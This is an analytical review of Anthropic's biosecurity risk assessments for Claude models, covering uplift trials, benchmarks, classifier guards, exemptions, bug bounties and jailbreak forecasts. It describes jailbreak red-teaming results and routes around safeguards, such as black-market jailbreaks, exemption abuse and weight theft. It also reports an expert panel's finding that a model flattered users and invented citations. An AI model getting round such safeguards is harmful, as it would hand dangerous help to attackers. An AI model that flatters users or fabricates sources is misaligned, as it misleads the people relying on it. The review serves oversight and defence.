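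The February report leaves out the doubling and gives only the experts' judgement, worded differently. It says that no example was "uniformly concerning for all experts", though some experts found some examples concerning. Unanimity is a demanding standard for calling an idea dangerous, because experts disagree about how promising most new research proposals are, and a weapons team would not need every outside expert to believe in its plan. It would be more informative to know how many experts were worried, and by how many of the plans, but the public documents don't say.

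Anthropic also found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With roughly ten people in each group, only a very large improvement would have been detectable, so this is weak evidence that progress had stalled. Opus 4.6 did score higher than Opus 4.5 on the automated creative biology test.

### The expert panel on Opus 4.6

Anthropic conducted new red teaming for the novel-weapons threat. More than a dozen virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers questioned a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards about every stage of a weapons project, from the first idea to release. The February report describes the exercise more modestly, as two days of conversations with a "bioengineering/biosecurity expert".

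The panel's members generally agreed that the model made research faster and broader, because it summarised literature well and generated many ideas quickly. But the panel also found that it could not consistently produce insights beyond the published science. It was overconfident, told users what they wanted to hear, invented citations, and presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence.

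How much these weaknesses reduce the risk depends on who is using the model. A novice who can't tell good ideas from bad ones could waste months on a bad one. The novel-weapons threat, however, concerns teams with expert backing, who could check the citations and discard the poor suggestions. For them, a source of many ideas might be useful even if most were worthless. Anthropic combined the panel's findings with its own quantitative risk model, which it has not published, and estimated that the uplift remained below its threshold. It added that Opus 4.6 might lower some barriers that come from tacit knowledge.

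The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also spent a week testing whether Opus 4.6 could give biology experts accurate protocols and usable ideas. The system card describes the exercise but reports no findings.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not need stronger protections than ASL-3, but warned that "the margin for future rule-outs is narrowing".

### Independent trials on paper and in the laboratory

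Participants in Anthropic's trials only wrote plans, so the trials don't show whether people could carry out those plans. Two independent studies published in February 2026, both using AI models from mid-2025, found very different results for computer-based tasks and laboratory work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult computer-based biology problems. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternately with and without AI, and 47 with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four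 tests that allowed the comparison.

The models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them, so testing novices with a model can underestimate how much it could help someone who used it well. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. However, they had models from several companies, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, so this is weak evidence about Anthropic's classifier guards.

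The laboratory study came from the research organisation Active Site and was the larger follow-up to Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), AI had begun to beat virologists on written troubleshooting questions, but nobody knew whether a novice could use it to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them.

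The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers. Participants attempted five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them a protocol. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

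Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI generally got further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. In a pooled analysis of the tasks, added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls this a positive trend.

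So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than nearly everyone expected, and AI made less difference than expected.

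### What a written plan predicts

The gap between the two studies shows that a high-scoring plan is poor evidence that its author could carry it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that presents the two results together, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Claude Opus 4, which raised scores 2.53-fold in Anthropic's planning trial, was also among the models available to the Active Site volunteers. The measures are too different to compare directly, since a rubric gives credit for a partly correct plan, while a laboratory task either works or doesn't. Still, the increase in plan scores does not mean that Opus 4 made an attack 2.53 times as likely.

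In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Anthropic's trials work better for ruling dangers out than for confirming them, because a bad plan is more informative than a good one. A protocol with six fatal errors will fail no matter how skilled the person carrying it out is, at least until someone corrects it. The trials will therefore become less useful as the plans improve.

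The laboratory result supports Anthropic's claim about its weaker models. Participants had full access to Sonnet 4 and stronger models, and most still could not complete the work. They also had advantages an attacker might lack, including a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A determined attacker might work longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better than volunteers with four hours of training.

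The way participants failed also makes the result less reassuring for newer models. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit skills, but participants did better than predicted even without AI. The AI group struggled more with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences and choose materials, because the models often got these wrong. A better model could fix such errors even if users' laboratory skills stayed the same. We therefore can't assume that a trial with Opus 4.6 would end the same way, and the capability table in Anthropic's known-weapons section includes no laboratory study of any model.

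Few other studies provide the missing evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a basic genetic engineering procedure using either an AI reasoning model or the internet. Hong and colleagues consider the earlier hands-on studies too small or too short to be conclusive.

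Developers still rely on written plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by another AI developer, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the new model Beam or an existing one, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small, contained a significant outlier and gave no statistically significant result. The trial compared the two models with each other and not with the internet, so it is hard to see how it could have measured uplift.

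The hands-on trials also tested the people least likely to succeed. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will become dangerous sooner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that people with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions than novices and are better at judging the answers. Active Site found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped, but almost all of its volunteers were close to beginners. The evidence on the expert-backed teams in the novel-weapons threat consists of Anthropic's small trials on paper and the opinions of its red-teamers.

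## Automated tests of biological knowledge and skill

Anthropic also runs automated evaluations, in which Claude works through a fixed set of questions or tasks without human participants and software scores the answers. Ho and Berg found that question-and-answer tests of this kind made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biorisk evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests are the only evaluations whose results outsiders can easily compare over time and between companies.

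### How an automated evaluation works

Each test uses a proxy, a task that requires some of the same skills as weapons work but is safer to test. For example, the creative biology test covers unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, so its questions don't spread dangerous knowledge. Anthropic says this reliance on proxies is one reason it's hard to tell from strong scores how much the model would help a real attacker.

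The scoring rule affects how impressive a result looks. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images. In the version Anthropic uses, the model gets credit for a question only if it picks out all the true statements and none of the false ones. If every question had five statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right, roughly the human experts' average. Someone who was right 86.5% of the time would get about 48%, roughly Opus 4.6's score. The model's score is more than double the experts' average, but its advantage on any single statement may be much smaller.

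A human baseline shows how people do on the same test, but baselines vary in quality. SecureBio notes that the experts who take its tests often answer only some of the questions. Its baseline for creative biology is preliminary and comes from biology PhDs who tried a subset of the questions.

Finally, Anthropic interprets the scores by comparing them with thresholds. On the long virology tasks, a score below 0.5 rules out the ability that would call for ASL-3 protections, while a score above 0.8 is a "rule-in", meaning positive evidence that the model has the ability. A score between the two calls for further evaluation. Anthropic treats these thresholds as reference points and not as conclusive on their own.

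A low score is reassuring only if the test drew out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 search tools and specialist software, let it reason at length, and improved the prompts after studying its failures. It also tested snapshots of the model from several points in training, including versions without safeguards, and reported the highest score. With safeguards on, refusals can hide what a model knows. When SecureBio ran a test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions but did better on the rest than OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5.

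### The February results

Anthropic reported the following scores for its ASL-3 models in February. A score of 0.8 means 80%.

| Test | Built by | Reported score | Point of comparison | Model that earned the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons** | | | | |
| Long virology task 1 | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | 0.89 | Threshold of 0.8 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Long virology task 2 | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | 0.912 | Threshold of 0.8 | Opus 4.5, according to the system card |
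| Virology with images (VCT) | SecureBio | 0.483 | Human experts, 0.221 | Opus 4.6 |
| LAB-Bench, four tasks | FutureHouse | Above the baseline on all four | Human baseline for each task | Opus 4.6 |
| **Novel weapons** | | | | |
| Creative biology | SecureBio | 0.603 | Biology PhDs, 0.14 | Opus 4.6 |
| Short computational biology tasks | Faculty.ai | Six of six lower thresholds and three of six upper thresholds crossed | Two thresholds for each task | Opus 4.6 |
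| Bioinformatics | Not stated | 0.732 | Human experts, 0.623 | Opus 4.5 |
| BioMysteryBench | Anthropic | 0.615 | Human baseline, 0.573 | Opus 4.6 |

In the long virology tasks, the model designs a workflow and laboratory protocols for obtaining a pathogen, and it must complete every subtask accurately to succeed. The score is the best of five attempts, so it measures the model's best performance rather than what a user would usually get. The LAB-Bench tasks cover reading scientific figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning cloning work.

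The bioinformatics test uses workflows from published papers to check whether a model can answer biological questions from raw sequencing data. The score of 0.732 covers only the questions that human experts also attempted; the score on the full test was 0.737. BioMysteryBench contains harder analytical problems. Both measure skill at ordinary research, which Anthropic considers relevant because a model that speeds up biology in general could also speed up weapons work.

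The system card includes one more test that the Risk Report leaves out, on the screening of DNA orders. Opus 4.6 did not reach the test's threshold.

The Risk Report gives no margins of error for the automated scores. If Opus 4.6 answered all 322 VCT questions, the choice of questions alone would make its score uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, much less than its lead over the experts. Its lead on BioMysteryBench is only 4.2 points, which could be due to chance if the test has fewer than about 500 questions, even if the human figure is exact.

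### Scores borrowed from other models

When another model outscored Opus 4.6, or Opus 4.6 had not taken a test, Anthropic reports the highest score by any other model. It labels the 0.89 as Sonnet 4.5's and the bioinformatics scores as Opus 4.5's. It does not label the 0.912, which its system card lists as Opus 4.5's.

The system card gives Opus 4.6's own virology scores as 0.79 and 0.9. The first substitution matters more, because 0.79 is just short of the threshold and the printed score is well above it. The second is trivial, and Anthropic later gave Opus 4.6's score on that task as 0.91.

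Using a borrowed high score is cautious when deciding whether a model needs strong protection, because it can't make Opus 4.6 look safer than it is, and Anthropic would have applied ASL-3 anyway. But it makes the gap between scores at the two protection levels look wider. The ASL-2 column gives Haiku 4.5's score of 0.76 for the same virology task. The columns differ by 0.13, whereas Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed by only 0.03.

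Anthropic's case for leaving Haiku 4.5 without classifier guards depends on the ASL-2 models being much weaker. Other results support this better. Sonnet 4 scored 0.635 on the second virology task and fell below the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench tasks, far below it on the figure-reading task. But a score of 0.76 is in the range where Anthropic's rule calls for further evaluation, and the capability table lists no human trial of Haiku 4.5.

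The ASL-2 column may contain another error. It lists a VCT score of 0.397 for Sonnet 3.7, but the system card lists the same score for Sonnet 4.5, an ASL-3 model. If the system card is right, the column overstates what the ASL-2 models can do. Either way, the VCT's threshold can't separate the two groups, since every model Anthropic lists beats the human experts.

Using Opus 4.5's score on the bioinformatics test in place of Opus 4.6's may understate the newer model's ability. Opus 4.6 might have scored higher, or it might have scored lower, as it did on the first virology task, where Opus 4.5 got 0.845. We therefore can't judge from the substituted score how good Opus 4.6 is at this work. The score does show that Anthropic could no longer rule out expert-level performance in Opus 4.5, and Anthropic presents no bioinformatics result that would rule it out in Opus 4.6.

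### Why passing the tests did not change the verdict

Claude beat every human baseline and crossed every lower threshold in the novel-weapons tests, yet Anthropic rated the risk as low. Anthropic treats these tests, like the virology trial, as rule-out tests. By February, most of them were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to be conclusive. Anthropic therefore based its rating mainly on the human studies.

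The basic logic is right, because designing a new weapon requires being able to analyse sequencing data, but most people with that skill couldn't design one. The human studies also test abilities that the question sets largely miss, such as whether the model can tell a promising plan from an implausible one. The expert panel reported that the model had poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, which is compatible with a high score in creative biology.

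A pass is still some evidence of danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance before a test that a model could give dangerous help, and that a dangerous model would certainly pass while a harmless one would pass half the time. After a pass, the chance of danger rises to about 18%. If a harmless model would pass 90% of the time, it rises only to 11%. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when a harmless model is less likely to pass, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely that is. Several passes together are weaker evidence than they would be if each were independent, because the same general improvement in a model can raise all its scores.

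Another problem with setting tests aside once models pass them is that only the tests they haven't passed remain as evidence, so the verdict can stay the same from one model to the next while the support for it shrinks. Choosing in advance a score that counts as positive evidence of danger would help prevent this. Anthropic has such a score for the virology tasks but not for creative biology, where it says it doesn't know where to set a pass mark. It warns that small gains on this test could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which a model crosses an important line without anyone noticing. Scores rose from 0.488 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.524 for Opus 4.5 and 0.603 for Opus 4.6. For the computational biology tasks, Anthropic doesn't explain what it would mean for a model to cross all six upper thresholds.

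It was therefore reasonable for Anthropic to rely more on the human studies, but doing so should have lowered its confidence. A model that fails an easy automated test clearly lacks the tested ability. Trials with about ten people in each group and the opinions of about a dozen experts can't provide the same assurance. They support the claim that nobody has yet seen Opus 4.6 give this kind of help. Anthropic goes further and says that its models "lack" the ability to help significantly with novel weapons, though it attaches "substantial uncertainty" to the risk rating.

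Two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that followed, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading of this wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already provide "significant help" because they make the relevant people more productive. It said it had meant a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert. Opus 4.6's test scores are much better evidence about whether it makes people more productive than about whether it provides help on that larger scale.

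### The removal of training data

Anthropic removed some training data to make its models less capable of dangerous work, and says this somewhat reduced their performance. It adds that a sophisticated attacker who had the model weights could plausibly undo the effect by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data).

If so, the February scores may understate what a thief could get out of Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested versions without safeguards, but removing a model's tendency to refuse doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. The report doesn't specify what Anthropic removed or how far the scores fell as a result. It also gives no results for a version with the missing material restored, so it's unclear how much better that version would score.

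This matters most for novel weapons, because the attackers could include state-backed teams able to steal the weights, and because the verdict depends on the model's limited ability, which fine-tuning might increase. Anthropic puts the remark directly below its table of scores but does not visibly adjust the rating for it.

SecureBio has helped developers with this kind of filtering. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that it supplied lists of dangerous topics and training datasets that informed the design of several leading models. They say this reduces the capacity for catastrophic misuse while preserving useful abilities, but they don't name the models or give measurements.

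### Newer models on the same tests

Anthropic has kept the virology tests, so it is possible to follow the scores from before Opus 4.6 to September 2026.

| Model | Long virology task 1 | Long virology task 2 | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.397 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.477 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.483 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.574 |
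| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The long virology tasks no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview scores only slightly higher, and Sonnet 4.5 still has the best result on the first task. The VCT shows more progress, but small differences mean little there too. When Anthropic updated the test's software, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order.

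SecureBio's own tests show that OpenAI's models score highly, as Claude does. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT and beat every human expert who had taken it. The model also scored 56.2% on a test of standard molecular biology methods and 64.7% on the test about dangerous human pathogens. On World-Class Bio, a set of 96 free-response questions covering knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

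SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that the best score on World-Class Bio had reached 68% by June. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship model, also did well on practical tasks. Given only the scientific papers describing a set of biological AI tools, it rebuilt the tools and recovered 82% of their published performance on average. SecureBio's scientists found that it gave experts meaningful uplift on work that could be used for good or harm, but that it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. Anthropic's panel had reported similar findings about Opus 4.6, although that model's scores were lower.

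SecureBio's separate BioTIER test measures whether a model refuses high-risk questions and answers safe ones. After its limited release, Sol answered 99% of the safe questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. On SecureBio's DNA-screening test, a version of Sol without safeguards got the highest score so far, but the version intended for release refused the task.

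These results don't measure how much more likely an attack has become. Mueller and Donoughe call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question and make it a priority for SecureBio's work in 2026.

### The tests that replaced the saturated ones

Anthropic used none of February's four automated novel-weapons tests in its chemical and biological testing of Mythos Preview in April. It dropped the creative biology questions because it considered red teaming a better source of evidence. It dropped the computational biology tasks because of new concerns about how they were specified and scored. Those concerns also make the February result of six out of six less reliable. Anthropic said both tests had played only a very limited role in its earlier assessments. In September it announced it would retire the DNA-screening test as well, because it doubts that the results reflect what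 would work in practice. Mythos 5.1 had not reached that test's threshold.

To test for risks from novel weapons, Anthropic turned to Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to develop gene therapies. In Dyno's first test, the model receives measurements for a small set of RNA sequences and must predict how other sequences will perform and design better ones. The sequences are unpublished, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology.

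Anthropic uses two reference points, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best human score. Mythos Preview's average was above the 75th percentile in both prediction and design but did not reach the best human score in either. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported that in July Opus 5 beat the best human in one trial. Mythos 5.1 did the same in one of its eight prediction attempts, and its overall performance was above the 90th percentile.

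In the second Dyno test, a model must predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly. Mythos 5.1, using reasoning alone, did better than a basic use of a specialised protein model. The test has no human baseline.

These tests are better than the ones they replaced because they use unpublished material, and the first also has a strong group of human competitors. But they cover only the computational part of the work. Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging models of this class, and its September conclusion about novel weapons again relied on weaknesses that human red-teamers found.

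Other organisations are also adding tests. In July, *Five Things* (2026) reported new benchmarks from SecureBio and the company Latch.bio, as well as OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, which tests reasoning in biology. But *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, criticises Anthropic for introducing no new automated novel-weapons test since at least 28 May. It also suggests that the RNA test gives the model too few resources to show its full ability.

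## The February evidence that the safeguards hold

The verdict on known weapons depends on the safeguards because Anthropic grants that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold for significantly helping people with basic training. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, is less tentative and describes the company's most powerful models as having this ability, in a passage dated 22 February 2026.

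When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, it aimed to put significant obstacles in the most likely routes to a weapon, not to block every route, and said it could not confidently quantify the risk. Its February report lists eight threat variants.

| Variant | How the attacker gets help | Why Anthropic considers the risk small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that an ordinary internet search turns up. | Such jailbreaks are rare. |
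| 2 | The attacker discovers an unpublished one alone. | Extensive testing finds few, and most seem to make the model much worse. |
| 3 | The attacker gets an unpublished one from someone else, perhaps on a black market. | The seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report it, and the purchase could expose the attacker. |
| 4 | The attacker obtains an exemption or exploits somebody else's. | Anthropic vets exempt users, monitors them and sets security requirements. |
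| 5 | The attacker steals the model weights. | Most attackers would find this very difficult. |
| 6 | Somebody else steals the weights and makes an unguarded copy widely available. | The thief would have to do so before Anthropic noticed and shut it down. |
| 7 | Anthropic redacted this variant. | |
| 8 | The attacker learns enough without any of the above, for example from questions that seem harmless. | Anthropic designed the classifier guards to limit this. |

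Anthropic published a similar list in 2025, and its wording has since become slightly more cautious. Anthropic used to call the abuse of an exemption "unlikely" and now adds "though not implausible". It described stealing the weights as very challenging for "the vast majority" of attackers and now says "the majority". In 2025 it said the safeguards were supposed to block attempts to get dangerous help through harmless-looking questions, and it now says they limit how well such attempts work.

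### Classifier guards

The guards are the main obstacle in variants 1, 2, 3 and 8. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse slightly more harmless questions.

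Before the May 2025 launch, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions to make about 10,000 test prompts. The guards blocked 99.7% of the prompts or the answers to them. They also blocked 98.3% of attacks that had worked in earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for an older version of the guards. They blocked only 72.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but Anthropic did not expect 100% because the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information.

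These percentages measure protection against attacks Anthropic already knew about. A new jailbreak could work every time against safeguards that stop 99.7% of known ones, so tests in which people invent their own attacks are more informative.

In one such test, a public challenge using questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past an earlier version of the safeguards on the first of eight questions. Only four got answers to all eight, which took each of them at least 33 hours and an average of 50. Even after getting the other seven answers, each needed at least three more hours of active work to get the last one. A grader also told participants whether their answers were good enough, which is feedback a real attacker wouldn't have.

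Fifty hours is still not much for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon, so the small number of successes among the 339 participants is a better reason for confidence. Anthropic also cautioned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to bypass than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms.

The challenge also produced some evidence that jailbreaks make answers worse. Across the eight questions, successful jailbreaks scored an average of 4.8 points for detail, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. The jailbreaks scored higher on one question, although Anthropic describes the unguarded model's scores as consistently much higher. Participants tended to move on as soon as they passed, so the gap probably overstates how much detail a patient attacker would lose. In later tests, some jailbreaks cut a model's score on PhD-level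 science questions from 74% to 32%. Others lowered it less, and Anthropic found that variability concerning.

The newer guards need less computing power and seem stronger. A quick check covers all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. This setup adds about 1% to the computing power used. In 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is nearly two attempts a minute, so many were probably automated or minor variations on each other. The hours, equal to about ten months of full-time work by one person, are a better measure of the effort.

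The public text of the February report gives no test scores for the safeguards then in use. Anthropic refers readers to the 2025 results but notes that the safeguards have "evolved significantly" since. Anthropic also regularly sends identical prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that all three block the same content. The report's main new evidence is the safeguards' record in actual use.

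### Users without the guards

Users who are exempt from the safeguards don't need a jailbreak and get full-quality answers. Anthropic allows one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them. It also offers Claude Gov, a version for American national security work, to people with Secret or Top Secret clearance, without requiring the safeguards. Anthropic sets no limit on the number of Claude Gov users beyond its computing capacity, and notes that millions of people hold such clearances.

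For exemptions, Anthropic's evidence consists of the procedures it describes. It vets applicants by hand and watches for leaked access keys. Since November 2025 it has exempted individual employees of large organisations who can show a need, instead of exempting the whole organisation as before. The public text gives no figures for applicants rejected, exemptions withdrawn or leaked keys found. Anthropic cites "ongoing monitoring of usage by trusted customers" as an obstacle to variant 4, but says in an appendix that it does not currently monitor the use of Claude Gov. The government's own vetting and isolated networks have to compensate for the lack of monitoring there.

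The number of exempt users matters because small individual risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 10,300 exempt users has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing their access or losing it to someone who would misuse it. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is then about 10%. If each user's chance were 1 in a million, it would be about 1%. Anthropic publishes no estimate of the actual rate, and it expects to grant more exemptions over time.

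### Security of the weights

A thief who took the model's weights could run it without any safeguards. Anthropic lists ten security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, a requirement that a second employee approve access to the weights, and a ban on unapproved software. The list is evidence of what Anthropic has built, but the public appendix includes no results from attempts to break in.

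Anthropic's claim excludes state-backed attackers, sophisticated insiders, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. These exclusions matter little for variant 5, because the individuals and small groups in the known-weapons threat could hardly match such resources. They matter more for variant 6, where the attacker only has to find a copy of the model that a more capable thief has released. Anthropic would then rely on shutting the copy down, which would be hard once people had downloaded it.

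### The bug bounty

Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside security researchers. Approved hackers sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a model with the safeguards in place. They try to make it answer eight harmful biology questions, and software scores how informative the answers are. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and less for partial successes. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 hackers have been active each month.

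The maximum reward for reporting a jailbreak used to be $26,000, which Anthropic calculated as $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. For the same 50 hours, the new maximum pays $900 an hour. Anthropic also watches for signs that jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere, which would give hackers a reason not to report them.

The number of active hackers is a poor measure of how hard they searched. If each spent one hour a month, nine months of the programme would total 900 hours, about half the time spent testing the newer guards. If each spent 20 hours a month, the total would be 18,000. Anthropic doesn't publish the hours or how many universal jailbreaks the hackers found.

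The eight fixed questions are another limitation. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others. A technique that fails on two of the eight would not count as universal, but it might be all an attacker needs. thezvi has repeatedly objected to Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks.

### How fast Anthropic fixes jailbreaks

Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, the risk depends on how long the fix takes. In 2025 Anthropic tested a quick way to fix jailbreaks, using about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming. It trained the guards on variations of the older half, and the success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could add days. Anthropic expected that it could often fix a jailbreak within 1 to 10 days, but that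 deeper flaws would take weeks or months.

By February Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks found through the bounty and by outside testers, though it said the fixes took longer than it had hoped. It did not say how long they took, but promised to return to the subject in its next report.

The 2025 experiment may help explain the delay. On one set of advanced biology questions, the retrained classifiers wrongly blocked 21.5%, up from 17.9% before retraining. Anthropic considers the effect on legitimate users when it chooses a fix, so it might be unwilling to use a classifier even if it can build one in an hour.

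### The forecast of one day in five to ten

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that few people have an incentive to look for them, and that it would notice and fix them quickly, but it gave no calculation. It repeated the prediction in February.

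If the forecast is right, an attacker would have plenty of access. A jailbreak would be available on 18 to 36 days of a six-month project, so someone with 60 questions could finish by asking two to four on each of those days.

The spacing of these days also matters. If each day independently had a 1 in 10 chance of being one of them, an attacker who got stuck would wait ten days on average for the next, and would have a 96% chance of getting at least one within a month. That would slow a project but not stop it. If all 18 days were consecutive, the attacker could ask every question they could foresee, but would then be without help for more than five months. This would be a much greater obstacle if, as Anthropic assumes, people need help with problems as they arise.

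The forecast therefore implies real protection only if the days when such a jailbreak is publicly available come in rare clusters, if jailbreaks make the model's answers much worse, or if the true share of such days is far below one in ten. Anthropic has some evidence for the last condition, because it knew of no such day since May 2025.

Anthropic treats any period when the safeguards fail and the model answers harmful questions as somewhat worse than a public jailbreak. It expected such periods to be rare. However, The Next Web reports that the safeguards were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months, and that this discovery led Anthropic to raise its February rating from "very low" to "low".

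### From "none found" to "rare"

Anthropic concludes that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks are rare because it has found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely its search was to find one. Publicly known jailbreaks are easy to find, so finding none is good evidence about variant 1. But someone still has to test whether a published technique gets past the safeguards on biology questions, because a person who posted it for other purposes may never have tried it on them.

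Nine months is also a short record. Suppose public jailbreaks appear at random and Anthropic would have noticed every one. If one appeared every three months on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in nine months, so we can be fairly sure the true rate is no higher than that. At that rate, one would be available on about 1 day in 18 if each stayed usable for 5 days, and on more than 1 day in 4 if each lasted 30 days, which is worse than Anthropic's forecast. The clean record is therefore more reassuring if fixes are quick. Anthropic might fix a public jailbreak faster than a private one, since public availability is one of the factors in how it responds.

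The inference is much weaker for unpublished jailbreaks. The firms that search the dark web have found none, but Anthropic admits that the firms may have failed to get into the places where people trade jailbreaks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a jailbreak is circulating privately. Finding nothing would lower that to about 5% if the firms had a 95% chance of finding such a jailbreak, but only to about 47% if they had a 10% chance.

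Anthropic also knows that unpublished universal jailbreaks have existed, because its own testing found "a limited number" of them. For variants 2 and 3, the important question is how many the testing missed. Comparing two independent searches would give an estimate. If each found ten jailbreaks and eight were the same, the estimated total would be about 12 or 13. If only two were the same, it would be about 50. Anthropic doesn't publish the counts needed for such an estimate. It does say that many of the jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, which is encouraging because fixing one may also fix others nobody has found.

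Later results suggest that the bounty hunters missed a lot. thezvi concludes from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. Its testers have advantages that an attacker lacks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, they could see the classifiers' scores for their attempts and use them to refine their attacks.

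In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September. Across eight questions and three generations of guards, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how many of the attacks were universal, or whether the system had inside information about the guards. Still, a bounty that yields little is weaker evidence of strong guards if an automated system can do better in two days, and attackers may eventually have similar tools.

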